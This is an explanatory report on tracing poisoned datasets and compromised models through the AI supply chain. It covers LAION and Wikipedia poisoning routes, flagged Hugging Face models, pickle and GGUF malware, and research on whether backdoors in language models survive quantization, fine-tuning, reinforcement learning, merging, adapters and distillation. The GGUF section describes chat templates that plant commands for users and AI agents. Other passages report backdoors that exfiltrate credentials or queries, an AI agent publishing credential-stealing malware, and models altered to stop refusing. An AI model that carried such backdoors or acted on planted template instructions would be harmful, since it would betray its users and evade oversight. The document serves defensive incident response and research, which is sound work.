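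The attack affects only people who download the data after the purchase, so its reach depends on how many still do. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the datasets they monitored and logged the requests, returning a "not found" error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. These took anywhere from a few hours to several weeks. For the slower ones, a single download date would be too coarse, so a responder would need to know when each image arrived.

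The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. Between LAION-400M's release in 2021 and their own download in August 2022, 183 million of its roughly 408 million images had changed. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. That was a small share of the 4.2 million domains with at least one changed image, so the check doesn't rule out an attack. Innocent changes are extremely common, so a changed image is very weak evidence of an attack. A change in a domain's ownership before the image changed is a better reason to investigate.

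Publishing the data itself as a fixed snapshot gives every user the same content, but an attacker can still tamper with the source just before someone takes the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict, usually to within about half an hour, when Wikipedia's regular snapshot will reach a particular article. An edit made shortly before then can enter the snapshot even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way if nobody limited the rate of edits or blocked the accounts. Wikipedia keeps the time of every edit, so responders who know which snapshot a developer used can look for malicious edits that had not yet been reversed when the snapshot reached the article.

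### What image digests cost

To defend link-based datasets, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a SHA-256 digest of each image along with its link. The downloading program then discards any image that does not match. LAION had already published digests for LAION-5B, but they covered only the text of the link and caption, so they would have matched for both labs in the example above. After the researchers contacted the makers of the affected datasets, LAION and others added digests of the images. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the most popular downloading tool.

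Checking images against their original digests reliably blocks the attack but also discards much good data. The researchers had the original images from Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million links from 2018. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the images that were still available. A perceptual hash would tolerate such edits, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

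A developer who cannot accept losing that much data can still compute and store the digest of every image used. Responders could then search for a poisoned image later, though the digests would not keep it out of the dataset. LAION computed its 2023 digests to protect users against poisoning and later used them for the recall.

### The records a forward trace needed

To find out whether a model had learned from the withdrawn entries, a responder would have needed five facts about its training data:

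- **The release.** LAION-400M, LAION-5B and Re-LAION-5B contain different entries.
- **The subset.** LAION-5B has an English part of 2.32 billion entries, a multilingual part of 2.26 billion and a part with no identified language of 1.27 billion. Many developers used much smaller selections.
- **The filters and their settings.** LAION reports that nearly all the suspected abuse links had an "unsafe" score above 0.95. A developer who could show that they had dropped everything above 0.9 would have excluded most of them.
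- **The download dates.** These limit what each link could have returned.
- **The list of files kept.** With a digest for each image, this settles the matter without relying on the other four.

Stable Diffusion's developers published a fair amount of this. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that the earliest versions were trained on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset that LAION selected with a model that predicts how attractive people will find an image. The model card for version 1.5 also listed the English part of LAION-5B and gave minimum image sizes and aesthetic scores. With those details and the original metadata, a responder could reconstruct a list of candidate links, though not the images that the developers received. But LAION has withdrawn the original metadata, and Re-LAION-5B omits the entries in question. An organization that recalls a dataset should therefore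 keep a restricted copy for tracing.

Stability AI's public response was much less specific. Its spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had trained its models on "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B and pointed out that Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without knowing the filter's settings, outsiders could not tell whether it had removed the suspect entries.

Google's Imagen shows why the exact dataset release matters. 404 Media first named the wrong LAION dataset, then corrected its story after Google said Imagen had never used LAION-5B. According to Google, only the first research version used LAION-400M, and that version was never released. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* nevertheless lists Imagen among the models whose developers disclosed training on subsets of LAION-5B. If Google's account is right, the later versions used neither dataset. The first version still needs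 a check against LAION-400M, which LAION collected from the same kinds of web pages as LAION-5B.

A small training set can be much easier to check for abuse material. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traces PLIP, a model for analysing images of diseased tissue, to a subset of 32,000 LAION-5B images. The paper warns that these may have included abuse material because PLIP's developers did not filter for it rigorously. If the 32,000 had been a random sample, the chance that it contained any of the 2,236 links would have been about 1 in 80, and a selection of medical images probably carried a lower risk. If the developers kept their list of links, they could check directly by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B, which would take minutes, and examining any entries that LAION had removed.

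### How often developers name their training data

Most public models come with far less documentation than Stable Diffusion. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 7.1% had a training dataset listed in the dataset field, and 29.6% had a base model listed. A forward trace that relied on the dataset field would leave out at least nine-tenths of the models on the site.

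Many of those models are experiments that nobody else uses, so the overall figure somewhat overstates the problem. Among models with at least one "like" and their ancestors, Jewitt and colleagues could link about 26% to a dataset, directly or through an ancestor. They could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 different dataset references to a dataset on Hugging Face.

The presence of a model card is a poor guide to its contents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of roughly two million models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models, but their quality and structure varied widely.

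Longpre and colleagues give a better picture of the models people use, because they paid trained annotators to read the documentation of the most popular ones and weighted the results by downloads. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers had named their training data and made it available. By 2025 that share had fallen to about 39%, and 43% of downloads were of models whose developers had not disclosed the data at all. Responders are therefore less likely to have this information, even for popular models.

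Large companies have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score of major developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the areas they disclosed least. Part of the fall may reflect new criteria and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A company can keep excellent records without publishing them, but its customers then have to wait for it to run the trace and tell them the result.

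## Flagged models on Hugging Face and the models built from them

Developers on Hugging Face declare a base model about four times as often as they list a training dataset, so more metadata is available for tracing one model to the next than there was for the trace from LAION-5B. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started from 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged and looked for code that mentioned them, applications that ran them, and other models built from them.

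### Where the flagged models turned up

The list came from Insights DB, a database of warnings that the security company Protect AI compiles by scanning Hugging Face. By April 2025 the company had scanned 1.4 million repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face stores each model and its history. The database has three types of warnings. Deserialization warnings concern code that runs when a program loads the model file, runtime warnings concern unsafe operations while the model is running, and backdoor warnings concern hidden changes to the structure of the model's calculations. The scanner does not look for poisoned training data.

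Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They noted which of the projects containing those files also published packages. They then used Hugging Face's records to find each model's declared parents and children, and the Spaces (hosted applications) whose code mentioned it.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | What those models led to |
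|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Declared children on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The GitHub figures somewhat overstate the danger. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software, and developers mainly use it in automated tests. The packages are fewer but probably matter more, because most are container images, which companies often run directly on their servers.

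Four models account for nearly half of the 419 children. Ultralytics' YOLO11, which detects objects in images, has 100, and the next three have 50, 32 and 24. A responder with limited time could start with those four.

The researchers also checked whether the flagged models had flagged parents. Of the flagged models, 3,765 (22.2%) declare a parent, but the scanner had flagged the parent in only 57 of those cases. Most of the suspicious content therefore doesn't seem to have been inherited, although the scanner may have missed it in some parents.

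Even so, the scanner flags children of flagged models unusually often. It had flagged 43 of the 419, or about 10%, while the full list of 16,977 is only about 1% of the repositories scanned by April 2025. The comparison is rough because the list dates from January 2026 and some of the 419 had never been scanned. But the gap is large enough to suggest that developers carry something over from the parent model, most likely the file format.

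### The tag that makes the trace possible

Tracing one model to another depends on a tag called `base_model`. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the tag belongs in the structured data at the top of the model card. Uploaders can type it in or use a form on the website, and many software libraries add metadata automatically when they upload a model. The tag contains the parent model's name on Hugging Face, or a list of names for a merge. Hugging Face works out whether the child is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge, unless the uploader states it.

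The tag is on the child's card, so a forward trace from a flagged model depends on what the developers of its children wrote. The trace could return nothing even if the flagged model is perfectly documented. The tag also gives only the parent model's name, not the commit (the saved version of the repository) that the child's developer downloaded.

Sometimes a third party proposes the tag after a model is uploaded. In August 2024, davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed adding it to another user's model in *Add base_model metadata*, and the uploader accepted. He proposed the same for another model that November in *Add base model metadata*, explaining that it would help people find fine-tuned and quantized versions. A forward trace would have missed both models until their owners accepted. An incident responder should therefore repeat a trace after a few weeks, because it may find models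 that were already on the site but had not yet been tagged.

### How complete the tags are

To judge how complete the `base_model` tags are, responders would need to know what share of *derived* models have one, and nobody has measured that across the whole site. The share of all models with the tag does not measure completeness, because models trained from scratch have no parent to tag.

Several findings suggest that the gaps are large. Many models have no model card, which is where the tag would go. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that models with known relatives nearly always have a card, but this is partly circular, because the researchers found relatives by reading tags. Longpre and colleagues had annotators record the parentage of 2,875 of the most downloaded models, because Hugging Face's metadata often lacked it. Obscure models are unlikely to be better documented.

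The text of a model card can fill some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 links between derived models and their parents, using cards with the structured data removed. A simple program listed every model name in the text in order of appearance. The list included the correct parent in 54.3% of cases, nearly always as the first name. The test covered only models whose parents were already known, so the program would probably do worse on models with no tag. Even so, a text search takes little effort, so responders should run one alongside the tag search.

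A single missing tag can hide a whole branch of descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* maps the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 declared descendants over five generations. Eighteen are direct children of IBM's model, and the other 128 all descend from two of those children. If the developers of those two models had left out the tag, a forward trace from Granite 3.1 would have returned only 16 models.

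Lineage datasets that researchers have cleaned for statistical work can also lack links that an investigation needs. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes keeping only the most downloaded parent of each merged model and dropping any link whose parent is missing from the dataset. These rules prevent double counting, but if an attacker's obscure model was merged with a popular one, the first rule would delete the link to the attacker's model. The second could delete every link to a malicious model that Hugging Face had already removed. Responders should therefore work from the original tags.

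An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. Software that generates one from these pages has the same limits. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the required structure, but much of the model-card information was weak or missing. These lists are easier to search than model cards, but they can't include a parent model that was never recorded.

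The count of 419 children is a lower bound, as Nguyen and colleagues say of their results generally, because it leaves out private models, models on other sites and children without tags. The GitHub search also missed programs that assemble a model's name from pieces while they run. Comparing the models themselves can recover some undeclared parents.

### One classifier and its 24 children

The most widely used flagged model in the study, apart from test models, is `lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student`, which Nguyen and colleagues shorten to lxyuan/distilbert-student. It classifies text as positive or negative, and people have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. The scanner warned that its weight file, which uses Python's pickle format, could run code when a program loads it. The researchers found the model's name in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Five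 of the repositories also publish container images that include the model.

Developers had fine-tuned the parent model into 24 declared children. Together, these had 11,925 downloads, just over half of the total for all 419 children in the study. Only four of the 24 had moved to SafeTensors, a safer format that stores only weights. The others kept the parent's `.bin` format, which relies on pickle. Most of the children had never been scanned, and scans of several others produced warnings about their pickle contents.

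A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some of these instructions make Python call a function. Rebuilding an ordinary model's weights takes a few such calls, and an attacker can add another that runs a command on the computer that loads the file.

When a developer fine-tunes a model, their program first opens the parent's file, and any malicious command in it runs at that point. Training then adjusts the weights in memory, and the program writes them to a new file. It normally generates fresh instructions for that file and does not copy the old ones. A child saved as `.bin` has therefore inherited a format that *can* carry an attack, but not necessarily the attack itself. What reaches the next user depends on what the developer did with the parent:

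| What the developer did | Does malicious code in the parent's weight file reach users? | Are the parent's learned weights kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-uploaded the file | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Fine-tuned and saved as `.bin` | Usually not, unless the code interfered with the new file | Yes, with changes |
| Trained an adapter | Yes, if users load the parent's original file with it | Yes, in the parent |
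| Converted the file to SafeTensors | No | Yes, exactly |

The file for an adapter built from a flagged model may itself be harmless, but people who use the adapter will usually download the flagged model as well. Scanning only the adapter would not detect this.

Conversion removes the malicious instructions because a SafeTensors file contains only numbers and a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights. The converting program copies the weights from the pickle file to the new one, so the model's answers stay the same. Reading the pickle file can still trigger the attack, so the person converting it should use an isolated machine or a loader that blocks arbitrary functions. They should also remove the old `.bin` file from the repository, because some programs may continue to load it.

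Conversion keeps the learned weights, so it also keeps any backdoor the model learned in training. It also doesn't clean the repository's other files, which can include Python programs that run when the user allows remote code. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had explicitly turned on that permission.

Responders therefore have to check both the child model's users' machines and its developer's machine after a real attack through a file like this one. The users may be safe if the developer saved a clean file, but the developer's machine opened the parent, and the attacker may have had access to it since. Lineage records help find those developers, even if the child's files look normal.

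### What a scanner warning establishes

A warning shows that the scanner found something in a model that could be dangerous, not that anyone put it there to cause harm or that it ever ran. Researchers disclosed about a hundred models with hidden code in February 2024, but most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, as l33tdawg reported in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). Those models did run hidden code, which a model doesn't have to do to be flagged.

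Nguyen and colleagues describe their figures as potential exposure and warn that automatically generated labels may be unreliable. They refer at one point to "confirmed malicious artifacts" but do not describe a working attack in lxyuan/distilbert-student. Its 655,000 downloads are therefore not evidence of 655,000 infections.

They also checked whether programs loaded flagged models in a way that would let the suspected danger take effect. They found 553 places in the code that did, 533 of which involved deserialization. About half of the 533 used loading functions that offered no safeguard, and the rest left the safeguard out or turned it off. Unsafe loading code is better evidence of risk than a model's name in a file, but an attack still requires malicious content in the model. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function has restricted what it will run by default, so some programs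 that leave out the safeguard may still be protected by it.

Before telling thousands of users to rebuild their machines, a responder should inspect the flagged file in isolation and find out which functions its instructions call. If those functions only reconstruct arrays of weights, converting the file is probably enough. If any of them opens a network connection or starts another program, every machine that loaded the file needs investigation.

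The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that an AI agent published on November 24, 2026. Its files contained a program for stealing credentials and no weights. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Blocking the first account name would not have stopped the second model. The configuration file directed programs to the attacker's Python code before they read any weights, so a check limited to weight files would have had nothing to examine.

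### When somebody else takes over a name

Tracing a model by name is reliable only if the name has always referred to the same model. The takeovers on Vertex AI and Azure showed that this is not always true. Unit 42 distinguishes two ways a name can become available to an attacker, and users are much more likely to notice one than the other.

If the owner deletes the account, downloads fail with a "not found" error until somebody takes the name, so users have some chance to notice. If the owner first transfers the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and downloads keep working even after the old account is deleted. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model under it, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model without any change to their own code.

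Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented dental company, DentalAI, and its model toothfAIry. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes the genuine model in March. DentalAI deletes its account in June, an attacker registers the name in August, and a university fine-tunes the attacker's model in September. Both children have the same entry:

| | Clinic's model | University's model |
|---|---|---|
| `base_model` tag | `DentalAI/toothfAIry` | `DentalAI/toothfAIry` |
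| Date of fine-tuning | March | September |
| Commit downloaded | `7be2…` | `e91d…` |
| Actual parent | DentalAI's model | the attacker's model |

A forward trace from the attacker's model returns both child models, so the clinic may withdraw an uncompromised product. A responder who remembers only the original company may make the opposite mistake and clear both. The dates help tell the two models apart, but they would be much less useful if the change of ownership and the fine-tuning had happened on the same day. The commit identifies exactly which version each child was built from.

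Developers can also prevent the substitution with the `revision` setting in Hugging Face's software, which specifies the commit to download. The attacker's new repository does not contain the old commit, so a program pinned to that commit stops with an error. The setting has to contain a commit hash, because a branch name such as `main` refers to whatever version is newest.

Pinning does not protect developers if the model was already malicious when they chose it, or if the original disappears. Unit 42 therefore recommends keeping a scanned copy in storage that the developer controls. It also advises searching for model names in comments, documentation and default settings, where its researchers found names that anyone could claim.

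These precautions seem to be uncommon. Nguyen and colleagues found no check of a model's digest or provenance in any of the recurring code patterns they extracted. The `base_model` tag has no place for a commit, so developers who pin the parent need to record the commit elsewhere, such as in the training configuration.

### Copies that survive removal

Copies of a malicious model can remain available after the original is removed from Hugging Face, just as copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. This happened in November 2026 with a malicious model in GGUF, a format people use to run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the weights and usually a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads.

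In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on November 26 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Together, the models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The word "victims" in the title is too strong, because one person can download a model several times and a download alone does not infect anyone.

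Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. The attacker had placed Windows spyware after the last block of weights, where the software that runs GGUF files never reads. The chat template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract the spyware and start it. The attack worked only if the user ran that command. The SafeTensors loader would have blocked the spyware because it rejects files with extra data at the end, but it would not have blocked the malicious template, which SafeTensors models keep in a separate file.

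The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false instruction to download a script and run it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that all three files were identical, although one had "qwen3.8" in its name and the others had "qwen3".

By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. It was called `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber` there, a name none of the Hugging Face copies had used. KIberblick identified it without downloading it, by comparing the SHA-256 digest in Ollama's listing with the one Düzgün had published. Searching for that digest finds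 all four copies, including the one that a search for the three Hugging Face names would have missed, as well as any renamed copies on a company's own computers.

Responders need the digest of every version of the Mir2k files in the repository's history, because the files changed after they were uploaded. KIberblick reports that the attacker uploaded them on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates and replaced the templates on November 26. The template is part of the GGUF file, so each replacement changed the file's digest. Somebody who downloaded a model on November 25 has the hidden program but not the command that starts it, and their file won't match the later version's digest. Pinning the first commit would also have kept out the malicious template, but not the hidden program.

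If Hugging Face makes a disabled repository's history unavailable, outsiders can't collect those digests. It would help if the company published the digest of every malicious version when it disabled a model. Users could then check their storage for copies without access to the original files.

Some copies are made to outlast the original. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members' archive that shares models over BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another. At the end of November, the archive listed 33 items, 23 of them models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. All 33 matched specific Hugging Face commits in size and digest. There is no sign that any are malicious, but if one were, removing it from Hugging Face would not remove it from members' computers.

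Such a copy would be fairly easy to identify because the archive's records link each file to an original commit. The archive's other metadata is less dependable, even when an entry's digest is correct. For example, the catalogue lists four quantized models under an Apache licence, but according to their original cards, the base model's licence applies.

As with Stable Diffusion, digest searches find only exact copies, and changing one word of a template changes the digest. Düzgün released a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden data but with the same weights, and the resulting safe file also has a different digest from the malicious one. A match is therefore strong evidence that a file is affected, but the lack of a match is little evidence that it is safe. A separate digest of the weights alone would connect the different Mir2k versions, because only their templates had changed.

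## Which derived models inherit a backdoor

Lineage records can show that one model came from another, but not whether a backdoor in the parent still works in the child. An exact copy has the same weights and therefore the same backdoor, even under a different name. Every other way of deriving a model changes the weights or trains new ones, and whether the child inherits the backdoor then depends on the kind of change and on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

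### How researchers measure survival

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger to which the model responds as the attacker intended. They also run the prompts without the trigger, where the attacker's response should be rare. To measure how much of the backdoor survives, they run the same tests on the parent model and on the child made from it.

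*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines persistence as a backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning divided by its success rate before. This ratio doesn't show how well the backdoor worked to begin with. In one of the paper's models, fine-tuning reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70% and another's from 69% to 48%. Both have a persistence of about 70%, but the first is still much more reliable.

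### Quantization

Quantization changes the weights only slightly, and backdoors often survive it. In one test in *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), the attack success rate was 99.8% at full precision, 99.8% after 8-bit quantization and 91.0% after 4-bit quantization. Five detection methods caught the backdoor in 2 of 10 experiments at full precision and in none after 8-bit quantization. If a responder has only the quantized copy of a suspect model, it is therefore worth finding the original to scan.

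However, a quantized copy of a model can have a working backdoor even when the original tests clean. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that appear only after quantization, and whether they appear depends heavily on the quantization method. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), an altered Llama model had an attack success rate of 0% at full precision and 92% after 8-bit quantization. The quantized model also misbehaved on 73% of prompts without the trigger, so much of the change was a general loss of safety training.

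Quantization can also remove a backdoor by damaging the model. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested altered models that read text in images. In one of them, the backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4-bit precision. At 8-bit precision it stopped working, and most of the model's ordinary answers no longer matched those of the unaltered model. Responders have to test the exact file users will run, because two quantized copies of the same model can behave differently.

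### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor. Cui and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor in three small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The backdoors made the models refuse to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers then fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean examples of the same task and then on programming and mathematics problems.

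In the two larger models, an ordinary backdoor planted with poisoned data fell from 46% to 0% (the larger Qwen model) and from 87% to 2% (Llama). A second backdoor, planted by editing the weights directly, started at only about 50% in those models but hardly changed. A third, designed to last, started at 100% in all three models and was still at 99–100% after both rounds.

The last figure partly reflects the researchers' choice to mix examples from the original task into the second round, as developers often do to preserve a model's existing skills. When they left these examples out for the larger Qwen model, the third backdoor fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task also fell. Training that preserves old skills may also preserve a backdoor, so a responder should ask what data the child model's developer used.

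A fine-tuned model can perform normally and still carry its parent's backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) fine-tuned a compromised model to classify news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean parent.

### Reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested both stages on coding agents, which are models that edit and run software. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, making the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker.

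The ordinary backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts before the developer's training began. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples of successful coding work, then trained it on clean tasks for 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated the process with a backdoor designed to last.

| Model | Backdoor | Success rate after fine-tuning | Success rate after reinforcement learning |
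|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | designed to last | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | designed to last | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | designed to last | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the weakening, and reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. The changes in the last column are only one or two prompts out of 100. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, one rate rose from 6% to 12% and another from 34% to 42%, but with so few prompts those increases could be due to chance.

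After all the training, both versions of the 7B model solved 9% of the programming tasks, so a developer could not have told them apart by their scores. But planting the backdoor in the 30B model cut its score on those tasks from 34% to 7% before the developer's training started. A buyer who compared the model with its advertised performance would probably have noticed the drop.

Reinforcement learning can also revive a backdoor that seemed absent. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that made the models send users' questions to an outside server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. After reinforcement learning on clean data, they did it on 40–98% of prompts like those in the training data and on 13–30% of unfamiliar ones. In one run,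 Qwen never contacted the server during the first 144 steps, so a test at that point would have missed the backdoor.

The same reinforcement learning failed to revive the backdoor when the researchers planted it with a smaller share of poisoned examples. But nobody could have predicted from a clean test whether the backdoor would return, so a model that passed before reinforcement learning needs testing again afterwards.

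Blocking the server would stop the leak but might not undo everything the model had learned from the server. In one experiment, the server's replies promoted a brand of 3D printer. Qwen's mentions of that brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%, including when it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the promotion and refused to repeat it.

### Merging

A merged model may inherit a backdoor from any of its parents. Merging sometimes weakens the backdoor because the clean parents' weights dilute the compromised parent's. *BadJudge* (2025) cites evidence that the backdoor's effect fades when the compromised model contributes about half of the merge or less, and recommends merging as a defence.

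Attackers can design backdoors to survive merging. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reviews two earlier attacks of this kind, one on image models and one on language models, in which the backdoors kept high success rates. It also presents its own attack, in which parents that appear safe separately produce an unsafe merged model. The altered Llama model that seemed harmless until quantization was also built to misbehave after merging. Testing each parent is therefore not enough to show that the merged model is safe.

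The proportion each parent contributed to a merge is useful evidence, but public lineage records often list only the parents. Even a contribution of just 10% from a suspect model lowers the risk only for an ordinary backdoor. Removing the backdoor from the merged weights is also difficult. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that the weights responsible for it are hard to separate from those the model needs for its normal work.

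### Adapters

An adapter can be the sound part of a compromised model or the compromised part of a sound one.

In the first case, a developer trains an adapter on clean data and uses it with a backdoored base model. The adapter adds a correction to the frozen base weights. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, and found that this correction is usually much weaker than the weights it is added to. The backdoor therefore often survives. Fine-tuning all the weights removes more of it because training can overwrite the affected ones. The risk therefore depends considerably on whether the developer trained an adapter or all the weights, which a record that contains only "fine-tuned from" omits.

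In the second case, the base model is clean and the adapter carries the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) considers a user who downloads such an adapter, cannot verify the adapter's training data, and merges it into the base model. This produces a single set of weights that looks like an ordinary fine-tuned model. If the merged model's card names only the base model, a forward trace from the adapter will miss the merged model.

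This case is easier to repair if the user kept the adapter separate. Removing it leaves the original base model, and a digest can confirm that the base is unchanged. Investigators can also compare the adapted model with a trusted base. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposes measuring, without knowing the trigger, how far an adapter shifts the internal pattern associated with refusing harmful requests. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but a backdoor unrelated to refusals might not cause one.

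### Distillation

A distilled model, or student, contains none of its teacher's weights, but it can still learn the teacher's backdoor, particularly if it learns from more than the teacher's written answers.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of distilling teachers that refused 99–100% of prompts with the trigger. Students trained only on the teacher's text refused 0–3% of these prompts, close to the 0–1.5% refused by models that were not distilled. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word refused 19–85.5% when trained on ordinary written instructions, although their training data contained no backdoor examples.

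A student model trained only on its teacher's text can still inherit a backdoor. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that ordinary backdoors mostly fail to reach the student, but that an attacker who can anticipate the kind of data used for distillation can build one that transfers. Mansurov and colleagues tried a trigger of that type and saw almost no transfer through text, so whether such triggers work seems to depend on the setting.

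The student may also respond to the trigger differently from the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families to refuse when a prompt contained the letters "tq". They placed the trigger at the end of the prompt when training some teachers and at random positions when training others. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student from the same family, using 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger. Finally, they tested teachers and students with "tq" and with six other pairs of letters, such as "zx".

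Selectivity is the refusal rate for the real trigger minus the average rate for the other six strings. A high value means that the model responds specifically to the trigger, while a value near zero means that it responds to the trigger as it does to any other odd string. The last column below shows students trained without a teacher on the same prompts, with human-written answers for all but the 150 triggered prompts, which had the refusal as their answer.

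| Family and trigger position | Teacher refuses: "tq" / other strings | Student refuses: "tq" / other strings | Student's selectivity (points) | Selectivity with no teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end | 99% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 51 | 1 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 91 | 89 |
| Gemma, end | 100% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 80 | 77 |
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | −3 | −1 |
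| Llama, random | 99% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma, random | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 54 | 10 |

The Llama teacher in the second row refused most prompts that ended in any odd pair of letters, while its student refused almost none except those with the real trigger. An investigator who tried "zx" on both would have noticed the teacher's unusual refusals but probably cleared the student. With random positions, the Gemma student learned a broader backdoor than its teacher's, and the Qwen student hardly learned one at all.

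The students trained without a teacher show where the backdoor came from. In the second and third rows, the backdoor worked almost as well in them as in the distilled students, so the 150 examples alone were enough to implant it. In the first row, the teacher was essential. Without this comparison, a responder would naturally blame the teacher in all three cases.

A developer who replaced a backdoored teacher model but reused its saved answers could plant the same backdoor again. A forward trace from the teacher would also miss any unrelated model trained on those answers. Responders should therefore trace the saved answers like any other suspect dataset.

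If responders know the trigger, they can search the distillation data for it. When Sumit and colleagues removed every triggered prompt from that data, the student models' selectivity was practically zero in all three families. They tested only one simple trigger on small models, so this result does not rule out a backdoor designed to pass through ordinary prompts.

Test results also depend on where the trigger appears in the prompt. Gemma teachers that learned the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused 44–89% of prompts with it in the middle. Their students refused only 10–14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but 85–88% with it at the end. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same prompts, with the trigger in several positions and with other strings for comparison.

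### Why a failed trigger test does not clear a descendant

No kind of link reliably removes a backdoor, so responders should keep every model in a forward trace from a backdoored model in quarantine until somebody has positive evidence that it is safe.

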